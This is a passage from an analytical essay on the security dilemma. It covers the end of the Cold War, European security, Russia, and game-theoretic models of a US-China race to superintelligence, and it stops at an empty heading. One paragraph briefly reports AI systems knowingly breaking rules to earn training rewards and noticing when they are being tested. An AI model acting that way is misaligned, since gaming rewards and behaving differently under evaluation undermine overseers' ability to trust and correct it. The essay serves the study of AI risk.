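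The timing of Gorbachev's change in policy mostly supports the explanation based on Soviet economic decline. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union spent 15 to 20 per cent of its GDP on defence, at least four times the American share. In 1987 it made 51,000 personal computers while the United States made almost 8.7 million, and Soviet officers worried that the next generation of weapons would depend on microelectronics. Yet Gorbachev at first planned to raise military spending, and he tried to end the war in Afghanistan by escalating it. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, his proposals became radical only in 1988, once his attempt to revive the economy had clearly failed. Between 1986 and 1988 the budget deficit grew from 2.4 to 8.8 per cent of GDP.

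Empathy does not explain that delay. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) shows that Gorbachev was already telling colleagues before Reykjavik that the Americans would never accept proposals that weakened their security.

But some large concessions came before 1988. The missiles that Gorbachev gave up in the INF Treaty took up only a small part of the defence budget, so their cost cannot have been the main reason. Brooks and Wohlforth can point to a broader economic motive, because in October 1986 Gorbachev warned the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities".

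Decline does not necessarily lead to retreat, either. Copeland expects declining great powers to become more aggressive while they still can. The Soviet Union was already the weaker side and had little to gain from attacking first, especially against a nuclear power, but it could have tried to hold on to what it had, as Gorbachev's predecessors did. Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, notes that Wohlforth himself dated the arrival of new ideas among the top leaders to 1982–83. But for several years those leaders limited military spending and otherwise kept to the old policy.

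Decline and empathy may have worked together, as the earlier formula suggests. A state with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and −10 had to be 92 per cent confident of its rival before showing restraint. If economic trouble takes 8 off the payoff whenever the state arms, the two payoffs from arming fall to −5 and −6, and the required confidence drops to 31 per cent, so the state can reasonably show restraint towards a rival it still distrusts. A leader who thought capitalist states inherently aggressive might not have had even 31 per cent confidence in them, so it mattered that Gorbachev had given up that belief.

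The best evidence for Gorbachev's empathy is his choice of which forces to cut. If he had only wanted to save money, he could have disbanded any half a million soldiers. He also withdrew tank divisions and river-crossing units that would have led an invasion of West Germany from the front line. NATO's planners worried about these forces most, and removing them also sent the clearest signal of peaceful intent.

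The views of Gorbachev's opponents support explanations based on Soviet decline. Many senior officers later said that the economy could not bear the military burden, and conservative officials favoured even deeper cuts in the cost of empire than Gorbachev did. But not all of these conservatives accepted letting allied governments fall in 1989. Brooks and Wohlforth report that the Politburo had privately ruled out invading Poland in 1980–81 as beyond its means, so economic weakness partly explains why Soviet troops did not intervene in 1989. In 1981, however, Moscow had pressed the Polish government to crush the opposition itself, so its willingness to let its allies lose power in 1989 suggests that its aims had changed too.

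Brooks and Wohlforth concede that decline alone cannot explain why Gorbachev sought closer ties with the West instead of just a cheaper rivalry. They attribute his choice to changes in the world economy. Western firms were sharing research costs and spreading production across many countries, and the Soviet Union could not keep up while it stayed out of these arrangements. English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objected that they had neglected the influence of the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev. Brooks and Wohlforth replied that he had misunderstood their research design. Jack Snyder (1988), writing while the changes were under way, had already linked the economic and intellectual explanations. He thought economic reform weakened the military-industrial lobby and strengthened the intelligentsia, who supported both Gorbachev and the new ideas. Economic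 change may therefore have helped determine which ideas won.

### How the West judged him

Soviet decline made Gorbachev's signals harder to read, because a predatory state that has run out of money may also cut its army. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that eight in ten peaceful states would make a large withdrawal, but that poverty raises the share of predatory states that would do so from one in ten to five in ten. Seeing a withdrawal then raises the estimated probability that a state is peaceful from 50 per cent to only 62 per cent, instead of 89. High military spending could also make Gorbachev's cuts less convincing. When the Politburo considered publishing the true size of the defence budget, he refused because people who knew how much the country spent would think his cuts absurdly small.

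American leaders responded differently to much the same evidence. In May 1988 Reagan said in Moscow that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. His successor, George H. W. Bush, took office six weeks after Gorbachev's speech at the United Nations and began a months-long policy review, because he and his advisers were not yet convinced that Soviet intentions had changed. The theory of costly signals fits Bush, who became much more confident of this after Moscow gave up control of Eastern Europe, but it fits Reagan less well because he changed his mind before the largest concessions.

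Personal trust may explain the difference. Wheeler and colleagues argue that understanding American fears was not enough to make Gorbachev act on them, because the United States might have exploited his concessions. He also had to trust Reagan, and their meetings gave him reason to. They reject the common view that verification can replace trust, arguing that a government makes itself vulnerable when it admits foreign inspectors to its missile sites, and will do so only if it already expects the other side not to abuse the access. They call trust a necessary but not sufficient condition of the INF Treaty. Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, also doubts that there would have been a treaty without it, and Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, interprets the end of the Cold War as a whole in terms of growing trust.

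It is hard to prove from one success that trust was necessary, especially when the participants later had good reason to remember their relationship as a friendship. Gorbachev's risk was also limited. After destroying every missile the treaty covered, the Soviet Union still had thousands of long-range nuclear warheads, which would have deterred an attack whatever Reagan's character. Nuclear deterrence therefore made it safe to try for an agreement, though trust probably helped the two sides reach one sooner and make it broader.

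Wendt's explanation has the least direct support, since the switch to unilateral concessions was at first a change of method. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, Gorbachev and his advisers still hoped in 1988 that both alliances would dissolve and leave the Soviet Union as one of two superpowers. They accepted a settlement on Western terms only between 1989 and 1991, when they had little left to bargain with. The Soviet state ceased to exist before any new identity could become established.

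The case is also weaker evidence about the security dilemma than it first appears. In Tang's view, Stalin's Soviet Union was a predator, so the Cold War did not begin as a security dilemma. If Soviet leaders still meant to hold Eastern Europe by force in 1985, the end of the Cold War was partly a matter of a state giving up an empire. Lebow (1999), in *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective*, accepts that Gorbachev's policies were the immediate cause of that end but thinks that studying only those years frames the question too narrowly, because the conflict had never been static. Still, the fears were real on both sides, and between 1985 and 1990 both governments acted in ways that reduced them without needing a world government.

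### A security community in Western Europe

In 1957 the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues described a more lasting way out of the security dilemma. They defined a *security community* as a group of people who have a sense of community, and institutions and practices strong enough to assure "dependable expectations of 'peaceful change'". Peace alone does not satisfy this definition, because it depends on what people expect. India and Pakistan have gone years at a time without fighting, but each keeps troops and missiles ready for use against the other.

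France and Germany meet the definition. In May 1950, five years after Germany's occupation of France ended, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting both countries' coal and steel under a common authority. Neither country could then secretly turn its steel industry to making weapons, so war between them would become, in his words, "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Six states, including France and West Germany, signed a treaty to set up the authority in 1951. France tested its first nuclear bomb in 1960 and can now destroy every large German city, yet German governments do not plan for a French attack.

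Booth and Wheeler claim that the members of the European Union have effectively transcended the security dilemma, though not the uncertainty behind it. No German minister can know who will govern France in twenty years. But the members do not aim their weapons at one another, so it no longer matters whether a French tank is offensive or defensive. They still misread one another's intentions, but this leads to bad bargains over fish or budgets rather than war. If this is right, Copeland is wrong to think that doubts about the future are enough to keep states competing for power, because Germany has the same doubts about France as any state has about its neighbour and does not guard against them.

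### What could have produced it

In his 1999 book, Wendt named four factors that can turn rivals into friends. *Interdependence* means the outcome for each state depends on what the others choose. *Common fate* means something outside the group, such as an invader, threatens all its members. *Homogeneity* means the members resemble one another, for example in their form of government. *Self-restraint* means each can count on the others to limit their own demands. He thought friendship required at least one of the first three as well as self-restraint, because states will not draw closer to a partner that might absorb them.

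Historical cases support his view that the first three are weak by themselves. Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914 but went to war that year. The European monarchies fought one another for centuries despite their similarities, and Arab states have shown little unity despite a common language.

A state can learn that others will restrain themselves if it sees them keep the rules for years or settle domestic disputes peacefully, as democracies do. A state can also bind itself by making a visible sacrifice before others promise to reciprocate. Post-war Germany did this when it accepted constitutional limits on using force abroad and subordinated much of its foreign policy to European institutions. All four factors were present in Western Europe, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to peace.

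Realists offer three simpler explanations. One is American protection. Since the 1940s the United States has stationed troops in Europe and promised to defend its allies, so France had less reason to fear a German revival. Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth write that these commitments served mainly to stop Soviet expansion until the Soviet collapse, and have since aimed to keep the region itself secure. On this view Western Europe has not escaped self-help under anarchy, because an outside power has partly played the role of a government. Wendt accepted that great powers sometimes play this role for smaller ones.

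A common enemy could also have held Western Europe together. Mearsheimer argued in 1990 that its states would probably return to their old rivalries if the Cold War ended and both superpowers left. Wendt answered in 1992 that four decades of cooperation might have given these states a European identity, so that "the European states of 1990 might no longer be the states of 1950".

Between 1991 and 2014 there was no Soviet threat, and a reunited Germany had the strongest economy in the region, but its neighbours did not form an alliance against it. Eleven states, including France and Germany, gave up their currencies for a common one in 1999. When Britain left the European Union in 2020, neither side moved troops. A common enemy may have helped to create the community, but it cannot have held the community together in the years without one. Mearsheimer's prediction remains only partly tested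 because American forces stayed in Europe.

Nuclear weapons, the last rival explanation, make war between France and Britain suicidal, but they do not explain why Italy, the Netherlands and Germany, which have none, feel no need to deter France. Wendt acknowledged that nuclear deterrence can make states safe enough to begin trusting each other, but pointed out that a state restrained only by weapons must keep watching for a rival that finds a way round them. The United States and the Soviet Union watched each other in this way for decades, whereas France and Germany do not.

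### Doubts about American protection

Since early 2025 the Trump administration has given Europeans reason to doubt that the United States would defend them. This doubt is an early test of how much their security community depends on American protection. If it depends heavily, we would expect European states to have started taking precautions against one another.

Western European states have rearmed, but they have done so together. In March 2025 Germany changed its constitution to exempt most defence spending from its borrowing limits, and in June NATO members agreed to raise military and related spending to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. In July Britain and France declared they would coordinate their nuclear forces. In March 2026 France announced it would enlarge its nuclear arsenal, and Germany agreed to work with it more closely. German rearmament frightened its neighbours in 1935. This time,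 some Polish nationalists still warn against German power, but the governments in Warsaw and Paris have mostly complained that Germany spent too little for too long.

This is what one would expect of a security community, but it is not yet decisive. The doubts about America arose while Russia was at war in Ukraine, so Western European states again had a common enemy. American troops and nuclear weapons were also still in Europe when governments made these decisions. Separating the explanations would require a Europe with neither a Russian threat nor American troops.

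The wider Atlantic community, which Deutsch's study also covered, looks weaker. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out using force to acquire Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, and in December Danish military intelligence described the United States as a possible security concern. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him over the island, several of which had sent small numbers of troops there. Within days he withdrew the tariff threat and said he would not use force.

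Wendt illustrated the deepest kind of restraint by observing that nobody in Washington considers conquering the Bahamas. A US president has since considered taking territory from Denmark, an ally, so this restraint is less secure than Wendt supposed. Deutsch's test is whether states have dependable expectations of one another, and Danish planners can no longer be quite sure of the United States. But the other European members supported Denmark, which suggests that trust among them does not depend entirely on American behaviour.

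### Why relations with Russia reversed

The gains of the Gorbachev years did not last. Booth and Wheeler quote a *Guardian* headline from April 2007 about Russia "threatening new cold war over missile defence". Russia suspended its participation in the treaty on tanks and other conventional forces that December, fought Georgia in 2008, seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. In February 2026 New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired without a replacement.

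The reversal supports Copeland's warning that a government's signals cannot bind its successors. It also fits the explanation that economic decline caused the Soviet retreat, since the Russian economy almost doubled in size between 1998 and 2008, just before Russia began to use force against its neighbours.

Russia's recovery cannot fully explain why it went back to war over what it had lost, because Germany also lost an empire and regained its strength. In 1990 Germany gained 16 million people and full sovereignty, and over the next decades it became the leading power in the European Union without threatening anyone's territory.

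Wendt's factors suggest some reasons for the difference. Russia and the West became interdependent, and by 2021 Germany was buying about half its imported gas from Russia, but this trade did not rest on trust in each other's restraint. After the Soviet collapse the two sides had no lasting common enemy, and Russia's political system grew less like those of its western neighbours as Vladimir Putin concentrated power. Russia never joined the institutions in which France and Germany had learned to rely on each other. Wendt had already named the weakness of the Soviet democrats as an obstacle to lasting change in 1992.

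Neither side saw enough restraint in the other. NATO admitted three former Soviet allies in 1999 and seven more countries in 2004, including three that had been part of the Soviet Union. NATO governments saw enlargement as protecting states that had asked to join, while Russian leaders described it as a threat. On this reading, the West failed to complete Wendt's fourth stage, in which the rival rewards the state that moved first. The West did offer Russia aid, a seat at the G7 and a council for consultation with NATO, but none of these rewards gave Russia a say over who could join the alliance.

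But fear of NATO only partly explains Russia's conduct. In 2021 Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and in September 2022 he annexed four Ukrainian provinces. When Finland joined NATO in 2023 and more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia, Moscow kept most of its army in Ukraine. A government driven mainly by fear of NATO would probably have guarded the new border first.

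## Game models of a race to superintelligence and what they assume

France and Germany took decades to learn to trust each other, but a government that expects a rival to build *superintelligence* (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) may think it has only a few years. Several researchers have modelled the resulting race as a game between two states. Some find a prisoner's dilemma, in which trust would not stop the race, and others find a stag hunt, in which enough trust would. The result depends mainly on how dangerous the players think the race is, which anarchy does not determine.

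### The structural case

A race to superintelligence fits the five-step argument for inevitability better than most arms races do, partly because the winner might be able to dominate everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". A superintelligence might, for example, find a rival's missile submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence, and so cancel the rival's nuclear deterrent. Leaders who believe this will think that restraint while a rival races is about as bad as being conquered.

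Rivals would also find it hard to judge who was ahead. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI "escapes easy counting" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise, and one side might have secretly hacked the other's systems before a crisis began. Both sides could then enter the crisis expecting to win.

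Civilian and military AI also look much alike. A data centre built to sell AI services could equally train a system for planning cyberattacks. States can therefore barely tell military forces from ordinary business, which is a more basic problem than the one Jervis raised of telling offensive forces from defensive ones. If superintelligence also favoured the attacker, the world would be in the situation Jervis called doubly dangerous.

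Finally, a small lead could suddenly become a large one. AI that helps design better AI may speed up its own improvement, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. In Copeland's theory, states worry about what a rival will want once it is stronger. They usually have years to watch a rival grow, but in an intelligence explosion they might have months.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to meet any bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, and they propose using that threat as a deterrent, much like mutual nuclear destruction. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful about sabotage. In Root's simplest model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse,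 whereas Jervis expected repeated play to help.

Some scholars doubt that the prize is so large. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between states more stable. Others think spies would soon erase any lead. Nobody has built superintelligence, so no government can check who is right. The structural case does not depend on the prize being real, since leaders who believe in it will still be afraid. But the fear is then caused partly by a belief about technology, as it was in 1914.

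### A race that defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the two assumptions behind the case for racing. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, understand this, and put their own survival first. They argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

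If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, a rival that understands the stakes has reason to attack the project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons it might not. The rival might not understand the stakes, but then it would not be racing. The project might stay secret, but it would need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Or the rival might hold back because it expects to win, but then the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. Espionage makes the problem worse, because a rival that can steal the research will keep up, and one that cannot has more reason to attack.

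The conditions that would give one state a decisive advantage also make it more likely to lose control of its AI. If AI improved gradually, other states would keep pace or intervene, so a decisive advantage is plausible only if AI improves extremely fast. That speed would leave engineers less time to learn how to control the system. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which could end democracy in the winning country.

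In their game, two states each choose restraint or racing. If both choose restraint, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two figures, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did and contradict their text.) The game is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. By the earlier formula, a state should choose restraint if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

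That low threshold depends on the wide gap between 10 and 2, which Katzke and Futerman assume rather than estimate. It also depends on the payoff of 0 for a state at an adversary's mercy. They call this the worst possible outcome, yet in their table it is only slightly worse than a mutual race. If it were worth −10, as in the earlier examples, the required confidence would rise from 11 to 58 per cent.

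Another of their examples shows how fear of a rival can outweigh fear of the technology. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. Suppose it also regards the two outcomes as equally bad. If it cares only about survival, it will build, even though it may be risking human extinction. An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

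A decisive advantage is plausibly linked to loss of control, but one does not necessarily imply the other. A sudden leap leaves less time for safety work without determining how much time that work needs. A government can believe both that superintelligence would dominate the world and that its own engineers would keep it under control. Such a government has no reason to accept Katzke and Futerman's payoffs.

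### When haste is worth the risk

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), studies a less extreme technology. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that matters to an economy or an army. In the model, two identical countries each choose either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk, and exactly one of them is certain to develop AGI.

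The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. When either accelerates, both bear a shared cost, written here as *K*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, war and loss of control. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *K*.

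The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while the other does not. Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second 2, and the slower country has a 20 per cent chance of being first. The expected gain is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. If the shared cost is 1, both countries accelerate whatever each expects the other to do, although both would be better off if both went slowly.

If the shared loss is above 2.4, the game becomes a stag hunt, so the report's title describes only half of its result. The confidence a country needs in its rival is the expected gain divided by the shared loss. It is 80 per cent when the loss is 3 and 20 per cent when it is 12.

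Mutual acceleration also remains stable however large the harm. This follows from the assumption that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If its rival accelerates, a country that goes slowly still faces the full danger and is less likely to win. The report acknowledges that the game would change if a second racer added to the danger, since a country could then reduce the danger by holding back alone.

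In another version, AGI may arrive in any period, and until it does the countries earn smaller returns from the AI they already have. Suppose each country picks a pace and keeps to it, and the shared cost is 1. If the chance of AGI is 10 per cent per period, mutual caution is stable when caution earns at least 0.16 more per period than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference has to be at least 1.4. Caution therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer.

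A country may well gain more before AGI arrives by accelerating alone. If so, both countries may still stay cautious while AGI seems distant if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. This can work only if mutual caution benefits them more than mutual haste and each can detect what the other is doing.

### When self-interest favours a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban in October 2025. In their model, a leading state and a lagging state each choose to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing carries no such risk.

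A safe victory is worth 1. A safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and more if the loser shares some of the benefits. Catastrophe harms both sides equally, and the model allows it to be much worse than defeat. The result depends mainly on how bad catastrophe is compared with how good winning is. The table applies their formulas to several cases:

| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses whatever the rival does |
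|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, but the outcome depends more on luck | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Evenly matched, loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning | Always | 1.0 |
| Its rival, with a 10 per cent chance | 3.7 | 16.8 |

Each number is a threshold for how bad catastrophe is relative to how good winning is. In the first row, both states race if catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each pauses without needing to trust the other.

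The last two rows describe a different problem. If catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning from 90 to 67 per cent, but the leader accepts this because it would probably still win, and safely. The laggard races because it has little to lose by cutting corners on safety. More trust between the two would not change this result.

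The thresholds are sensitive to the risk of racing. If leaders put that risk at 7.5 per cent instead of 15, the first figure in the table rises from 1.6 to 2.5, even though racing also adds less speed in that case. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the government AI safety institutes founded since 2023. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but not how a head of government would weigh catastrophe against victory.

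The modeled "moratorium" is also weaker than the word suggests, because when both states pause, one of them still goes on to win safely. The model therefore shows when governments would prefer careful over hasty development, but not when they would agree that nobody should build superintelligence, which would deny both the prize.

### Three risks and the threshold for trust

Rendall and colleagues identify three risks in a race, and each affects the payoffs in a different way.

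At most one side can win the race, and it may not be the United States. The value of mutual racing is an average of the values of winning and losing, so it is worth much less than victory.

A race could also lead to war. Automating weapons faster would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a nuclear power that is falling behind might let machines decide when to launch. Fear that a rival is about to pull ahead could make states quick to strike. Taiwan, the most likely place for a war between China and the United States, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless, but they think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The risk of war lowers the value of mutual racing. It also lowers the value of racing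 alone if the state that holds back might attack the one that races.

The remaining risk is that humans lose control. An AI system may pursue goals that its designers never intended, and it need not be hostile to do great harm. Rendall and colleagues cite recent incidents in which AI systems knowingly broke rules to earn training rewards, and note that advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them. A race takes time and money away from solving such problems. A state that stays out of the race still faces this risk, because a rival's uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten it too.

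To see how these dangers affect the trust a state needs, take the earlier example in which mutual restraint is worth 4, racing alone 3, and restraint against a rival that races −10. Only the value of mutual racing changes:

| Value of mutual racing | Restraint pays if the chance that the rival shows restraint exceeds |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12/13 (92%) |
| −6 | 4/5 (80%) |
| −10 | Any chance above zero |

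As in the earlier case of a ruinous war, racing protects a state less as a mutual race comes closer to being as bad as defeat. In the last row, racing gives no protection, so the state loses nothing by restraint and may gain the better peace.

The example gives racing alone a payoff of 3, which suits dangers that arise only when two states compete. But a lone racer can also lose control. If that risk lowers the payoff for racing alone to −5, the required confidence in the second row falls from 80 to 31 per cent. If a lone racer's mistake would also harm the state that held back, lowering the payoff for restraint against a racing rival to −14, the required confidence rises to 47 per cent. Restraint is therefore easier when the danger comes from haste than when it comes from anyone building the technology at all.

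*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely disaster must be for the race to become a stag hunt. It assumes that if neither side builds superintelligence, both stay as they are. The chance of disaster must exceed 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 per cent if it is only as bad as winning is good.

A race is a prisoner's dilemma when each state is tempted to exploit a rival that is holding back. Such a rival is not going to win, so how bad it would be to lose does not affect the temptation. A state that fears defeat more needs to be more confident that its rival will hold back, but this fear cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That weakens the structural case considerably, because the fear of losing is its most vivid element.

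### Leaders who doubt the danger or want to win

Leaders act on the payoffs they believe they face. If they think the danger is exaggerated, the first row of the table still applies to them and they need 92 per cent confidence in their rival, however dangerous the race really is.

Both sides must believe in the danger. Suppose an American president values mutual racing at −6 and needs 80 per cent confidence in Chinese restraint to hold back, while the Chinese leadership values it at 2 and needs 92 per cent confidence in American restraint. If the Chinese leaders are only 85 per cent confident, they will race. The president, knowing their view, has good reason to race too. Abraham and colleagues therefore make cooperation depend on a shared assessment that the risks outweigh the prize. In Wendt's terms, the belief has to be intersubjective, and neither government can create it alone.

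Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they experience it directly. This doubt makes a preventive war less likely, because few leaders would risk one over something they do not believe in, but it also makes policymakers careless about losing control.

Some leaders may accept the danger and race anyway. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. In the reworked example, a leader who values racing alone at 5 instead of 3 again faces a prisoner's dilemma, even when mutual racing is worth −6. A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that leaders might have such a preference for reasons other than patriotism, such as the hope that superintelligence would save them from ageing and death.

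*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) starts from this attitude. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By this definition, a country that slows down for safety becomes less secure if its rival does not, so both cut safety to the minimum. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion is built into the formula, which gives no weight to the harm an uncontrolled system would do. The formula may accurately describe what some governments want, but those preferences are not a consequence of anarchy.

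A race may also have more than two players. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone, since one that ignores safety may finish first. They recommend doing safety research and sharing it even with rivals, since no state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States similarly once shared information with the Soviet Union about locks to prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

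In these models, better safety methods can make racing more attractive by making it less dangerous. In the RAND example, methods that cut the shared cost from 3 to 2 would turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. The methods could still be well worth having, because a race they encouraged would be less likely to end in disaster, but they do not replace an agreement to slow down.

### Verifying restraint

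States that prefer mutual restraint still need a way to tell whether the other side is complying. Katzke and Futerman argue that inspection can be enough even if it is far from perfect, because in a stag hunt a state wants to cheat only if it suspects its rival of cheating.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows that inspection can deter cheating even in a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries agree to stop improving their AI. If both comply, each gets 2.5. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time. If inspectors do catch it in time, the other country resumes work and both end up in an open race worth 1 to each. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 per cent, because a cheat can then expect about 2.5, the same as by complying. That chance is enough to deter a calculating government, but it gives the other side little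 reassurance, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

Inspectors also have less time to detect cheating as the pause goes on. In Gan's main example, the weaker country is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. But chips keep accumulating during the pause, so after two years it would need less than six months. A shorter warning requires more intensive inspection, and after about 19 months the inspection costs more than the agreement is worth. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the two countries would never sign.

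Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The mechanism applies more generally and resembles the earlier case of the state that needed five years to rearm. It also suggests that countries would have more time to respond if they limited the supply of new chips as well as their use.

Gan counts only the resources that inspection requires, but governments also fear what inspectors might learn. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because inspection thorough enough to prove compliance often reveals too much about a country's defences. Katzke and Futerman accept that this probably rules out a treaty on AI in general, which armies and businesses will use everywhere. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, because building it would require the largest data centres, which satellites can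 see and states could keep separate from the computers that run military AI.

That separation may be hard to maintain. Companies train their most capable general systems to sell them, so a treaty would have to limit projects that are already part of the economy. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run better algorithms will allow superintelligence to run on widely available hardware. If so, inspectors who count chips and visit data centres could delay a race by some years but not rule one out.

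## How far the US-China AI race has been chosen

The game models differ mainly because they assume different beliefs about the prize and the danger. The belief that China is racing to build AGI or superintelligence before the United States does has strongly influenced Washington. If it is true, American leaders have limited room for restraint. If it is largely false, China has not joined the race, and American efforts to win it may be giving China reasons to join.

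### The story of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the belief in a US-China AI race is largely false. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win. Ó hÉigeartaigh compared American talk of a contest for lasting global dominance with how people in China describe their own work on AI, and found important differences. In passages quoted by Amadori, Behrens, Alfour and colleagues in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that the stronger versions of the story came almost exclusively from the West, often from people who stood to gain from investment or lighter regulation. He did find a race between companies, most of them American.

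*When the chips are down* (April 2026), which he later wrote with three co-authors, examines how the story spread. One of the co-authors, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, sets out much of the evidence in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. The evidence comes from advertisements, congressional testimony, industry submissions, and the careers and funding of people who shaped American policy.

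The story began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed American defence circles. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI asked US intelligence officials for billions in public funding, saying that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a privacy scandal, warned that restricting facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a Californian bill on safety testing, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in an argument for looser copyright rules.

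Official bodies adopted the story too. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, though it offered little evidence that China had one. The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance. It proposed removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the armed forces. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, compares the plan's approach to the space race because the plan treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor.

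In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. Abiri accepts that AI raises real security problems but argues that the extra speed brings little advantage, because rivals soon catch up. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months.

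The story of a race could be true even though many companies found it useful, as Snyder's work on interest groups also shows. It matters more that people have used the story to support opposite policies, because this means we can learn little about China from their appeals to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter limits on selling chips to China so that the United States stays ahead. Nvidia, which designs the chips, has said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

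Commercial interests do not explain everything. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that President Biden's senior officials had brought up China in every background conversation and were unusually blunt about it in private. They seem to have believed what they said. Their chip controls also cut Nvidia off from customers, so the industry as a whole did not get its way. Liu traces some of the officials' ideas to research bodies that worried about AGI, and notes that a foundation with close links to Anthropic had funded two of them. The foundation is also the main funder of Transformer, which published Liu's article. These connections help explain why officials feared a race to AGI in particular, but some officials would probably have worried about China's growing technological power anyway.

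### What China appears to want

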